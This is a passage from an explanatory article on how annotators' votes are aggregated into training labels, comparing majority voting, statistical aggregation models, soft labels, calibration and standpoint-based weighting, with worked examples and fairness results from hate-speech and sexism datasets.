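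Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of how the result can overturn a majority. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators vote for category 1, but they also give that label to 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2. The third votes for category 2 and rarely gives that label by mistake. Multiplying the share of each category by the three annotators' rates gives

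category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The majority label therefore has a probability of only 11%. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but even if the two categories were equally common, the outvoted label would still be more probable, at 66%.

The same arithmetic cancels out the votes of a careless annotator who chooses category 1 for 90% of items whatever they contain. A biased annotator can still be useful, because the method estimates the bias and corrects for it.

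Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, including those with words that trained annotators had often disagreed about. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question has no single answer.

MACE, a later system, uses a simpler model of annotators. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) assume that on each item an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label by habit without regard to the item. MACE estimates how often each annotator does which. An annotator who gives the true label on 60% of items and flips a coin on the rest would be right 80% of the time.

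Hovy and colleagues compared MACE with majority voting on three tasks with expert labels. MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 93% to 94% on putting events in order. On the third task, choosing a word's meaning, both methods reached 99%. Majority voting was already accurate on these tasks, which left little room for improvement.

MACE is the purest form of the view that outvoted labels are mistakes. When two annotators disagree, the model treats at least one of them as spamming, because it has no category for a sincere difference of opinion. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that annotators who try can still be wrong, but they assumed otherwise to keep the model simple. The assumption is harmless when the task is to put events in order, but when the task is to label offensive posts, a careful annotator who applies a different standard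 could end up with a low trust score.

### When one vote in three is enough

Annotators can also be better at recognising one category than another. Suppose 10% of posts contain a veiled threat, and each annotator recognises such a threat 30% of the time but wrongly reports one in 1% of other posts.

A vote for "threat" is now strong evidence, because it is 30 times as likely on a real threat as on another post (0.30 ÷ 0.01). A vote for "no threat" is weak evidence, since annotators give it to most real threats as well, and it multiplies the odds of a threat by only 0.70 ÷ 0.99 = 0.707. The odds start at 1 to 9. If one annotator in three reports a threat, they become

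(1 ÷ 9) × 30 × 0.707 × 0.707 = 1.67

or 1.67 to 1, which is a probability of about 62%. The outvoted label is probably right, even though there is one true answer and all three annotators are equally skilled.

Majority voting throws most of these votes away. At least two of the three annotators recognise a real threat with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, so the majority label finds only about 22% of threats. In 1,000 posts, 100 of them with threats, the results would be:

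| Rule | Threats found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 22 | fewer than 1 | 79 |
| Any one vote | 66 | 27 | 61 |

Adding annotators makes majority voting worse at finding threats. It finds 16% of them with five annotators and 10% with nine. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse here because each annotator is more likely to miss a threat than to see it. This problem isn't visible in the annotators' overall accuracy, which is 92%. Overall competence is an average over different situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and Dietrich and Spiekermann state a version of the theorem that requires voters to be right more than half the time in each situation.

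Upweighting outvoted labels is a crude way to recover the threats that majority voting misses. If the vote is 2–1 for "threat", the outvoted "no threat" label has only a 1.4% chance of being right, but a label temperature above 1 boosts it as much as a lone vote for "threat".

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, study annotators who are reliable on one category but not another. They call people who are good at the rarest category "minority-class specialists", where the minority class is a label and not a social group. If everybody else always misses the rare category, majority voting reliably finds it only if more than half of the annotators are specialists, even when the specialists are perfect.

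Their own method extends Dawid and Skene's by estimating each item's difficulty as well as how good each annotator is at each category. Across 16 real datasets with two labels, majority voting recovered an average of 73% of the items in the rarer category, Dawid and Skene's method 81%, and the new method 86%. On the three datasets with more than two labels and a strong imbalance between them, the figures for the rarest category were 19%, 30% and 37%. Three datasets are too few to say much about the size of the gain, but majority voting did badly on all of them.

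A method can recover more rare labels and still score worse overall. On a set of product classifications with three votes per item, the new method raised recall for the rarer category from 61% to 83%, but its macro F1 was 0.71, against 0.77 for majority voting. Macro F1 averages a score over the labels and penalises false alarms as well as misses. Dawid and Skene's method had a recall of only 64% on the same data but the best macro F1 of the three, 0.84.

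A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows that a developer needs to know how each annotator's reliability varies by category. With three annotators per item and error rates that depended on the true category, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. Weighting each vote by the annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority voting. A single score can't show that an annotator is reliable when reporting a threat but not when ruling one out.

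### What happened when models learned the least-chosen label

All these methods look for the outvoted labels that should have won. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) tried a much more extreme policy on two datasets about sexism. To study what majority voting leaves out, they gave every post the label that the fewest annotators had chosen, which goes further than any label temperature. "Minority" in their title refers to how few annotators chose a label, not to who those annotators were.

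The EDOS dataset contains 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, each labelled by three trained annotators who could choose among 11 kinds of sexism. Pandya and colleagues picked out five that they considered subtle and especially harmful: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescension and support for mistreating individual women. These made up 10.9% of the labels under majority voting and 26.1% under the least-chosen rule. Condescension had the largest proportional rise, from 0.9% to 4.6%, although in the test data it rose only from 3.3% to 4.1%.

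The increase shows that majority voting removes subtle categories more often than obvious ones, but it doesn't show that the removed labels were right. A rule that favours rarely chosen labels will make rare categories more common even if annotators choose them by accident.

The other dataset, which Pandya and colleagues call GE, has 5,700 tweets, each with individual labels from five crowdworkers. The share of tweets labelled sexist rose from 31.5% to 34.3%. The share that the trained models predicted to be sexist rose far more, from 31.5% to 43.4% for BERT and from 28.3% to 48.6% for RoBERTa. (The paper gives the BERT increase as 9.9 points, but its percentages differ by 11.9.) Pandya and colleagues conclude that models can amplify a bias in their labels.

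The annotators were unanimous on 66% of the tweets, and because there are only two labels, the least-chosen rule reverses the majority label on the remaining 34%. The share of sexist labels rose by only 2.9 points, so about 18% of all tweets must have changed from "not sexist" to "sexist" and about 16% the other way. The rule therefore favored the annotators most alert to sexism on some tweets, but it also relabeled as "not sexist" roughly half of the tweets that most annotators had called sexist. Macro F1 fell from 83 to 69 for BERT and from 84 to 68 for RoBERTa, apparently because the reversed labels are much harder to predict from the text.

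Newer research on sexism has used milder methods and found milder effects. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in it. Soft labels left macro F1 about the same. They brought models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator let the models reliably predict which comments people would dispute. This is what one would expect if outvoted labels are mostly random slips, although 6,731 comments may also be too few to learn from.

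### Were the outvoted annotators wrong?

Pandya and colleagues also checked whether the outvoted labels made sense. They drew 100 disputed posts at random from each dataset, and one expert marked each disagreement as "valid" if a reason could justify the outvoted label, and as noise otherwise. The expert judged 69% valid on GE and 76% on EDOS. In one valid case, a post said a woman deserved to be executed with a hydrogen bomb. Two annotators had marked it as not sexist and the third as incitement. Missed sarcasm was a common source of noise.

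These percentages are rough, because the sample of 100 posts gives a margin of error of about 9 points and only one person judged the disagreements. Pandya and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older language model, judge the same disagreements, and it matched the expert on 87% of them. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two judges who each called about 72% of cases valid at random would agree on about 60%.

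Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Pairs who disagreed on a label had highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Those who disagreed had probably read the post the same way but applied different thresholds when labeling it. In research cited by Xu and colleagues, annotation error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

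So it's hard to argue that outvoted labels are mostly careless. But a label can be defensible and still be wrong, and other figures from Pandya and colleagues suggest that this is common. When the question on EDOS was whether a post was sexist, the expert's label matched the majority label on 96.6% of posts and the least-chosen label on 85.1%. Those two labels differ only on disputed posts, so the percentages imply that the expert sided with the outvoted annotator in at most 18% of disputes. That is close to the 20% calculated for a 2–1 vote, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation assumed 80% accuracy. An expert may also share the majority's blind spots.

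### Errors that annotators share

The 1.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that annotators make their mistakes independently. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), Dawid and Skene's method relies on a version of this assumption, that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. People who defend the statistical view generally accept that real annotators' mistakes aren't independent. Annotators read the same text, often come from similar backgrounds, and have trouble with the same things. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names.

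The result in the example changes a lot if some posts are harder than others. Average accuracy is still 80% if each annotator is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the posts and 35% of the time on the rest. The hard posts might, for instance, contain slang that few annotators know. The lone vote in a 4–1 split is then right 32% of the time instead of 1.5%. Among the hard posts alone, it is right 86% of the time.

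Real errors seem to cluster this way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) measured how far annotators departed from a shared consensus label and found that the error rate varied more than twice as much between documents as between annotators. But even in the example, the majority label is the better guess for a 4–1 post picked at random. The lone vote becomes the better guess only if the developer can tell which posts are hard.

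Shared errors also undermine the methods that estimate reliability, because those methods judge annotators by how well they agree with one another. If most annotators share a blind spot, the few who lack it will look unreliable. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) proved a related result about incentives. When workers share a prejudice and there are no true labels to check them against, there is always a stable outcome in which everyone reports the prejudice. A small number of trusted labels is enough to rule that outcome out. A developer worried about errors that affect a particular social group could therefore gain more from a few hundred carefully checked posts about that group than from a better way of combining votes, provided that the people checking the posts don't share the blind spot.

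### Questions without a single answer

The other premise is that there is a true answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that this can depend on how a question is worded. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to ask about a fact. Similarly, "Does this post threaten violence?" may have one answer for everybody, but the answer to "Do you find this post offensive?" depends on who is reading. An annotator outvoted on the second question hasn't made a mistake, so the calculation that gave a 1.5% chance of being right doesn't apply. Some researchers keep the statistics but assume a separate true answer for each group of annotators.

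Most labelling tasks lie somewhere in between, and the two datasets in Kurniawan and colleagues' fairness study fall at different points. Whether a legal problem involves elder law is closer to a question of fact than whether a post is offensive. The clear fairness gain was on the legal problems, where it is more plausible that each item has a single right answer. This result fits the rare-category calculation at least as well as it fits the idea that outvoted labels help by preserving different values, though a comparison of two datasets can't show which explanation is right.

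## The case that the gain comes from softer training targets

A third view is that models mostly don't learn from what outvoted annotators said, so it matters little whether those annotators were insightful or mistaken. Majority labels push a model towards near-certainty on every item, including those that divided the annotators. Anything that makes its probabilities less extreme will then bring them closer to the annotators' vote shares. If this is the main reason outvoted labels help, a developer could get most of the benefit by using a fixed rule to soften the targets or the outputs. The elder-law specialist's vote would then help the model no more than a vote for an area of law picked at random.

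### Softening without the outvoted labels

Label smoothing softens the training targets. It takes a fixed share α of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all K labels, including the majority label itself. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, writes the target as

majority label: 1 − α + α/K

every other label: α/K

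With two labels and α = 0.4, every post gets an 80/20 target. That matches a 4–1 vote but is too uncertain for a 5–0 vote and too certain for a 3–2 vote.

| Vote (A–B) | Soft label | Label temperature 2 | Label smoothing, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 80/20 |
| 4–1 | 80/20 | 67/33 | 80/20 |
| 3–2 | 60/40 | 55/45 | 80/20 |

Temperature scaling is a form of calibration that softens the outputs of a finished model. The model computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number T above 1 before the conversion makes the probabilities less extreme. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model gives label A a probability of 98%, the odds are 49 to 1. At T = 2, the odds become √49 = 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87.5%. Developers usually choose the T whose probabilities best fit the majority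 labels on data outside the training set.

Output temperature uses arithmetic similar to that of label temperature, but it changes the predictions after training and needs only majority labels. Label temperature is applied to the annotators' votes and changes the targets before training. Output temperature divides every score by the same number, which keeps the scores in the same order, so the model's top-ranked label and its majority-aligned accuracy stay the same.

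### How much of the improvement needs the votes

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues measured how much these methods achieve. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five crowdworkers had judged to be cyberbullying. The workers also rated the comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of them. The researchers trained two versions of one model with the same data and settings, one on the majority labels and the other on the vote shares.

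The models were scored by Brier error, the sum over the three levels of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment moderate and 40% call it severe. A model that outputs 98% and 2% has an error of 0.38² + 0.38² = 0.29. Setting the output temperature to 2 changes the output to 87.5% and 12.5% and reduces the error to 0.15, even though the model has learned nothing new about the comment.

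No model could reach zero, because five votes are only a small sample of what people think. If the whole pool of annotators would split 60/40 on a comment, a model that output exactly 60/40 would still have an average error of 0.48 ÷ 5 = 0.096 when compared with sets of five votes. Bisharat and colleagues estimate the minimum error across all the comments at 0.069. The true minimum is probably a little higher, because they assume that the whole pool would agree whenever all five annotators do.

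| Step | Outvoted labels used? | Brier error |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | No | 0.294 |
| Output temperature | No | 0.182 |
| Calibration map fitted to majority labels | No | 0.164 |
| 12-parameter map fitted to vote shares | Only for calibration | 0.144 |
| Training on vote shares, then the 12-parameter map | For training and calibration | 0.137 |
| Estimated floor | | 0.069 |

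The error fell by 0.157 in total. Output temperature accounts for 71% of that fall, and the map fitted to majority labels brings the figure to 83%. Only the remaining 17% required outvoted labels, and most of that came from using them to calibrate a finished model. Training on the vote shares accounts for the last 0.007 of the fall.

The 12-parameter map can move probability from one level to another specific level, which a single temperature can't do. This helps because outvoted labels follow a pattern in this collection. When the majority label was mild, 96% of the outvoted labels were moderate. A developer can learn that pattern without knowing how people split on any given comment. When the researchers fitted the map with one label per comment, the error was 0.146, almost as low as with all five.

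The order of the steps affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each. Training on vote shares without calibration reduced the error to 0.155, so the shares do help. But calibration removes most of the same error, so adding the shares afterwards reduces it only a little more.

Bisharat and colleagues also trained two models on softened majority labels. The first used label smoothing, which moved 10% of the probability off the majority label, and had an error of 0.271. The second used SORD, which spreads probability across the levels according to their distance from the majority level. With their settings, every comment with the majority label "mild" gets a target of about 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe, however the five workers' votes were split. That model's error was 0.167, so a fixed rule achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that real vote shares brought before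 calibration. Label smoothing achieved about a sixth, so the improvement depends heavily on how the labels are softened.

With the 12-parameter map added, both of these models had an error of 0.143, compared with 0.137 for the model trained on vote shares. The difference is small but probably real, because the model trained on vote shares beat each of the others in nine of ten test splits. When the researchers hid one label per comment from both training and calibration, the model trained on vote shares predicted the hidden label with lower Brier error than the majority-trained model in all ten splits. But it had no clear advantage on the 487 comments whose majority label was "severe".

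The calibrated majority-trained and share-trained models had almost the same macro F1, but they chose different labels for 19% of the comments. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Still, training on vote shares might change a model's decisions in a way that adjusting output temperature can't.

The researchers repeated the comparison on EPIC, a collection of texts labelled as ironic or not, and ConvAbuse, a collection of conversations with AI systems graded for abuse. Output temperature closed 63% of the distance to the floor on EPIC and 27% on ConvAbuse. Adding the map and training on vote shares raised these figures to only 67% and 32%. Output temperature therefore produced most of the achievable improvement on all three collections, though no method came close to the floor on ConvAbuse.

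### Men's and women's labels

A model can fit the vote shares better without being fairer. EPIC records the annotators' gender, so Bisharat and colleagues could check whether the fit improved more for one gender than for the other. Men and women called texts ironic about equally often, but their majority answers differed on 26% of the texts. The table shows each model's Brier error against each group's labels.

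| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Trained on majority labels, then calibrated | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

The model trained on vote shares fit both groups slightly better than the calibrated model did, and both improvements were statistically significant. The gap between the groups was 0.037 for the calibrated model and 0.038 for the model trained on vote shares, a difference well within chance. Relative to women's error, men's error fell from 89% to 85% to 84% over the three rows, so equality measured as a ratio got slightly worse.

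Bisharat and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to the model's single output for each text. Suppose equal numbers of men and women label two texts. On one, 20% of the men and 60% of the women see irony, and on the other the percentages are reversed. Both texts get the same soft label, 40% ironic. The label doesn't record how each group voted, so it doesn't indicate which group's reading the model should follow. The model can give only one probability per text, and moving it towards 60% on the first text would match the women better and the men worse.

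Training a single output on soft labels can still narrow the gap between groups if the majority labels are regularly closer to one group's labels. On the first text, the majority label is "not ironic". A model that gives that label a probability of 1 has a Brier error of 0.08 against the men's shares and 0.72 against the women's. If it learns the soft label instead, its error is 0.08 against both. The gap didn't narrow on EPIC as a whole, perhaps because part of it is sampling noise. Bisharat and colleagues point out that it is harder for any model to match a group whose labels are fewer or more divided.

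The EPIC test compares groups of annotators rather than the people a model serves. A model could serve seniors better without matching senior annotators better, so the EPIC result doesn't contradict the gain on legal problems. It does show that a model can fit everybody better while the gap between groups stays the same.

### A better fit on disputed comments and a worse one on the rest

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels improved fit on disputed items and worsened it on unanimous ones in MuDAS, their collection of Arabic YouTube comments labelled for sexism. This pattern suggests that soft labels mainly made the model's predictions less certain in general. If the model had learned which items people disagree about, its predictions would have become less certain on those items and stayed certain on the others.

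They measured distance as twice the difference between the model's probability of "sexist" and the share of annotators who chose that label. Suppose a model gives each of two comments a 10% chance of being sexist, and training on soft labels raises both to 20%. The distance falls from 0.47 to 0.27 if one of three annotators called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.20 to 0.40 if none did.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared soft labels with majority labels in eight combinations of language model and test set. With soft labels, predictions were clearly closer to the annotators on disputed comments in seven combinations, but clearly further from them on unanimous comments in six. The average distance over all comments fell slightly, which on its own would have looked like progress in learning about disagreement.

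They also tested how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed comment than about a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%. The models trained on majority labels scored 58–65%, and those trained on soft labels scored 60–66%. Soft labels did better in seven of the eight combinations, but never by more than four percentage points, so training on them taught the models only a little about which comments people dispute.

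Carelessness probably doesn't explain the annotators' disagreements. Each annotator correctly labeled at least 95% of the check comments, which had clear answers. When annotators saw a comment a second time, they gave it the same label 93% of the time on average. Their disagreements may well have been sincere, but with three labels per comment, the models learned little from them beyond the general softening of the training targets.

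### An early test of soft labels and fairness

van Raalte (2024), in *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis, compared majority and soft labels directly on fairness. The data were about 40,000 social media posts labelled for hate speech by annotators who had given their age, gender and race. For the posts that each group had labelled, van Raalte divided the model's rate of hate speech predictions by the group's own rate of hate speech labels. A ratio of 1 means that the model flags posts as often as the group does. The thesis treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias against the group.

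| Annotators | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Black and Latin | 0.70–0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |
| White | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Older women | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Older men | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Younger women | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Younger men | 0.99 | 1.25 |

van Raalte concludes that soft labels reduced the bias against groups with few annotators. All of those groups did move closer to 1, but the ratios for the other groups also rose by roughly 0.2. The model trained on soft labels simply flagged more posts. Among the groups defined by age and gender, the difference between the highest and lowest ratios grew from 0.22 to 0.30, and the ratio for younger men overshot to 1.25. Among the racial groups, the difference hardly changed.

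With soft labels, the model caught an average of 59% of hate speech, up from 51% with majority labels, while its accuracy fell slightly. A developer might get much the same result by letting the majority-trained model flag posts at a lower probability, which would also tend to catch more hate speech. Because the thesis compares only majority and soft labels, it can't show whether the improvement depended on what the outvoted annotators said.

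### Could softness explain the gain on legal problems?

The label temperature experiment does not settle whether the gain comes from softer targets, because raising the label temperature also makes disputed targets less certain. Kurniawan and colleagues did not train any model on the legal problems with targets that were softer but contained no information from the outvoted lawyers.

Softer predictions could even raise their fairness score without changing any of the model's answers, because the score uses probabilities. Suppose all the lawyers mark one group's problems as property law, but only 60% of them do so for another group's problems. A majority-trained model gives property law a probability of 99% in both cases. Its soft F1 is 2 × 0.99 ÷ 1.99 = 0.99 for the first group and 2 × 0.60 ÷ 1.59 = 0.75 for the second, so the fairness ratio is 0.76. If the model gave property law 80% in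 both cases instead, the scores would be 0.89 and 0.86, and the ratio would rise to 0.96. The model would fit the second group better and the first group worse, without having learned anything about either group.

The soft F1 loss, the weakest of the methods that used the votes, brought no significant fairness gain on the legal problems. Kurniawan and colleagues note that a model trained with it can put all the probability on the majority label. This offers some support for the softer-targets explanation, since the outvoted labels may not have helped without softer outputs. But such a model has also failed to learn from the outvoted labels, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

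Fairness stopped improving once outvoted labels had more than their natural weight, even though the targets kept getting softer. Softness could still be the cause, because targets that are too soft can make a model too uncertain. In Kohli's experiments, label smoothing fitted the annotators' shares best at α = 0.2 and did worse at 0.5.

Other researchers could check this explanation without any new training. They could take the majority-trained model's published predictions, choose an output temperature on the development set, apply it to the test predictions and recalculate the fairness score. If temperature alone produced most of the fairness gain, the outvoted labels would not be needed to explain it.

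A more decisive control would keep the softness and remove the content. In a simplified version, where each lawyer picks one area of law, it would work like this:

1. Sort the training problems by majority label and by how the vote split, so that all the 4–1 votes for property law are together.
2. Shuffle the outvoted labels between the problems in each set.
3. Train a model on the shuffled labels and compare its fairness with that of models trained on the real vote shares and on majority labels.

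Three invented problems, each with four votes for property law, show the effect:

| Problem | Real outvoted label | Shuffled outvoted label |
|---|---|---|
| A retired woman signed her house over to her son | Elder law | Family law |
| A neighbour built a fence in the wrong place | Not a legal issue | Elder law |
| A separating couple can't agree who keeps the house | Family law | Not a legal issue |

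Shuffling the outvoted labels among problems keeps each problem's majority label and 80/20 target, and the total number of votes for elder law. But it moves the specialist's vote for elder law to a dispute about a fence. If the model trained on shuffled labels were as fair as the one trained on real votes, softer targets would be the better explanation for the gain. If it were no fairer than the majority-trained model, the gain would depend on what the outvoted lawyers said about particular problems.

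The labels have to be shuffled across client groups. If they were shuffled only within each group, a model could still learn that seniors often need elder law. Even shuffling across groups preserves some information, such as how often elder law comes second to property law. Adding a model trained with label smoothing to the comparison would show how much that general pattern helps.

On a task with only two labels, the majority label determines the outvoted one, so researchers can't shuffle which label the minority chose. They could instead swap whole vote splits between posts with the same majority label. For example, a post with a 5–0 vote would trade splits with a post that had a 3–2 vote. This would test whether it matters which posts annotators disagreed on.

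Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a shuffled control on images, but they moved each image's entire set of votes, including the majority label, to another image. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. This confirms that labels have to match their images, but it can't show how much the outvoted labels contributed.

### What the vote shares add

The best evidence that vote shares do more than soften the training targets comes from Kohli, who tested label smoothing at five strengths. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 3,113 sentence pairs had labels from 100 annotators, so the vote shares were unusually precise.

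Kohli measured KL divergence and entropy correlation. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' vote shares, and zero is a perfect match. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is least certain about the pairs that divided annotators most, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.49 |
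| Majority labels, then output temperature | 0.212 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Soft labels | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Label smoothing achieved 57% of the improvement in KL divergence that soft labels did. Adjusting the output temperature achieved only 16%, apparently because this model wasn't very overconfident. Neither method helped the model predict which pairs people would dispute. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at all five strengths of label smoothing. Kohli found an even wider gap between smoothing and soft labels with a second language model. Scoring the models against 20 annotators whose votes weren't used in training didn't change the conclusions.

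The reason is that label smoothing treats every item alike. With α = 0.5, it fitted the most disputed third of the pairs better than soft labels did, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third, its divergence was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 for soft labels. Weaker smoothing (α = 0.3) fitted clear and disputed pairs about equally well, but soft labels fitted both better.

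Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found similar results on images. By their main measure of fit, label smoothing closed about 47% of the gap between majority labels and soft labels. Mixup, a standard technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels, closed about 80%. But with both methods, the model's uncertainty matched people's disagreement less closely than with plain majority labels. The correlations were 0.21 for label smoothing, 0.25 for mixup, 0.29 for majority labels and 0.39 for soft labels.

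These image and sentence collections have about 50 and 100 labels per item, whereas the Instagram comments have five and the Arabic comments three, which may explain much of the difference in results. When Kohli trained on smaller samples of the annotators, ten per item were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but the entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. If 80% of all annotators would choose one label and 20% the other, a sample of five will be unanimous about a third of the time and show no disagreement. The gains on Instagram may therefore be small because each comment has so few labels, rather than because the labels contain little useful information.

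An average of 5.5 lawyers labeled each legal problem. Kohli's figures suggest that this is too few for a model to learn reliably which problems lawyers dispute. If the fairness gain on those problems came from more than softer training targets, the other source was probably the information about which areas of law the outvoted lawyers named. The shuffled control would remove that information.

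## The case that it matters who gave the label

Even if a shuffled control showed that the outvoted lawyers' choices helped the model, a developer couldn't tell from the vote shares whether a lone vote came from an elder-law specialist or from a lawyer who skimmed the description.

Some researchers conclude that a label's weight should depend on the annotator's relation to the text, not on a count of votes. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for putting one group's judgement first: its members may know more about the matter, or they may have more at stake. One reason can hold without the other. If Black annotators turned out to be no better than others at recognising racist posts, the argument from knowledge would fail, but one could still hold that the people a post attacks should have the most say in what happens to it. Accuracy scores could not test that claim, because it is about who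 should decide.

### The standpoint argument

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy about how people's social position affects what they can know. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, apply it to annotators. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. What people know depends partly on their social situation.
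2. On some subjects, marginalised people can reach a more accurate understanding than people who benefit from the existing order.
3. Whether a text demeans a marginalised group is one of those subjects.
4. Members of the group are more likely than other people to have reached that understanding.
5. Members should therefore have more influence over the labels of such texts, because developers recruit more of them or give their votes more weight.

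Knowledge clearly depends on circumstances. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention hate speech in Spanish, where insults vary so much between countries that an annotator from one may miss an insult used in another. That alone would justify matching annotators to dialects, even if nobody were marginalised. The elder-law specialist's vote deserves extra weight for the same reason.

The claim that marginalised people have an advantage needs evidence case by case. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga agree that whether a standpoint helps, and how much, depends on the context and can be studied empirically. They expect an advantage with hate speech because the majority often fails to notice demeaning terms in everyday talk. Some studies that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite fit this expectation. Feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about what counts as hate speech.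 Annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. These studies show that the groups judge differently. Showing who was right is harder, because any expert brought in as a referee also has a social position.

The weakest step is moving from the claim that an annotator's understanding matters to the claim that group membership matters. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, stress that people have to achieve a standpoint, by thinking critically with others about the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. Outsiders can achieve a standpoint that some members lack. Recruiting more annotators from the group may therefore make a developer falsely confident without adding the missing knowledge. Demographic data usually cover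 things like race and age, not this kind of engagement, so a developer who weights labels by group is using membership as a proxy for it. Fazelpour and Fleisher also deny that every minority view deserves to be kept.

### When a lone vote points to a social minority

Many datasets have no demographic data at all, so it matters how much a vote reveals about the voter. Suppose a group makes up 10% of annotators and every member flags a certain post as offensive. The other annotators see nothing wrong with the post, but 10% of them flag it by mistake. Out of 1,000 annotators, 100 members and 90 others flag the post, so about 53% of the flags come from the group. If the others' mistake rate is 5%, the group supplies 100 of 145 flags, or 69%. In general,

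share of flags from the group = g × h ÷ (g × h + (1 − g) × m)

where g is the group's share of annotators, h is the share of members who flag the post, and m is the rate at which others flag it by mistake. The table uses a group that makes up 10% of annotators.

| Others' mistake rate | Flags from the group if every member flags | Flags from the group if 60% of members flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 25% |
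| 10% | 53% | 40% |
| 5% | 69% | 57% |
| 1% | 92% | 87% |

These figures apply only to posts that offend the group. In a mixed collection, most flags have other causes. If 10% of posts offend the group, and all annotators, including members, mistakenly flag 10% of the other posts, only about 17% of all flags come from members. That is more than their 10% share of annotators, but a developer who upweighted every outvoted flag would mostly boost other people's mistakes.

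A developer learns far more from a vote when they know who cast it. In this example, an anonymous flag is 1.9 times as likely on a post that offends the group as on one that doesn't (19% against 10%), while a flag from a known member is ten times as likely (100% against 10%). Majority labels lose nearly all of this information, because with five annotators, a post that offends every member of the group gets a majority of flags only about 5% of the time.

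Neither knowing who voted nor reweighting the votes helps on the 59% of posts where none of the five annotators belongs to the group. Real collections have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues report that in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Asian annotators gave about 8% of the labels on posts targeting Asian people, while white annotators gave 76% of the labels on posts targeting white people.

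A developer can respond by sending each post to members of the group it targets, or by training a model on the posts that members have labeled and having it predict how they would label the rest. Most of the research has focused on prediction.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

In early work, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. A majority vote over the outputs scored 59.5 on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels.

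The separate outputs raised fewer false alarms, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. One post they missed said it was fine to be a Nazi. All its annotators had labelled it hateful, but only 44% of the outputs did. On six emotion-labelling tasks, the separate outputs did better on joy and sadness and worse on the other four emotions, but most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

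All these scores treat the majority label as the right answer, so they can't show whether the model serves any social group better. The model also identifies annotators only by anonymous numbers. It is useful to the fourth view because it predicts each annotator's label, and a developer can combine those predictions by a rule other than a majority vote.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose that rule. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. Their system works as follows:

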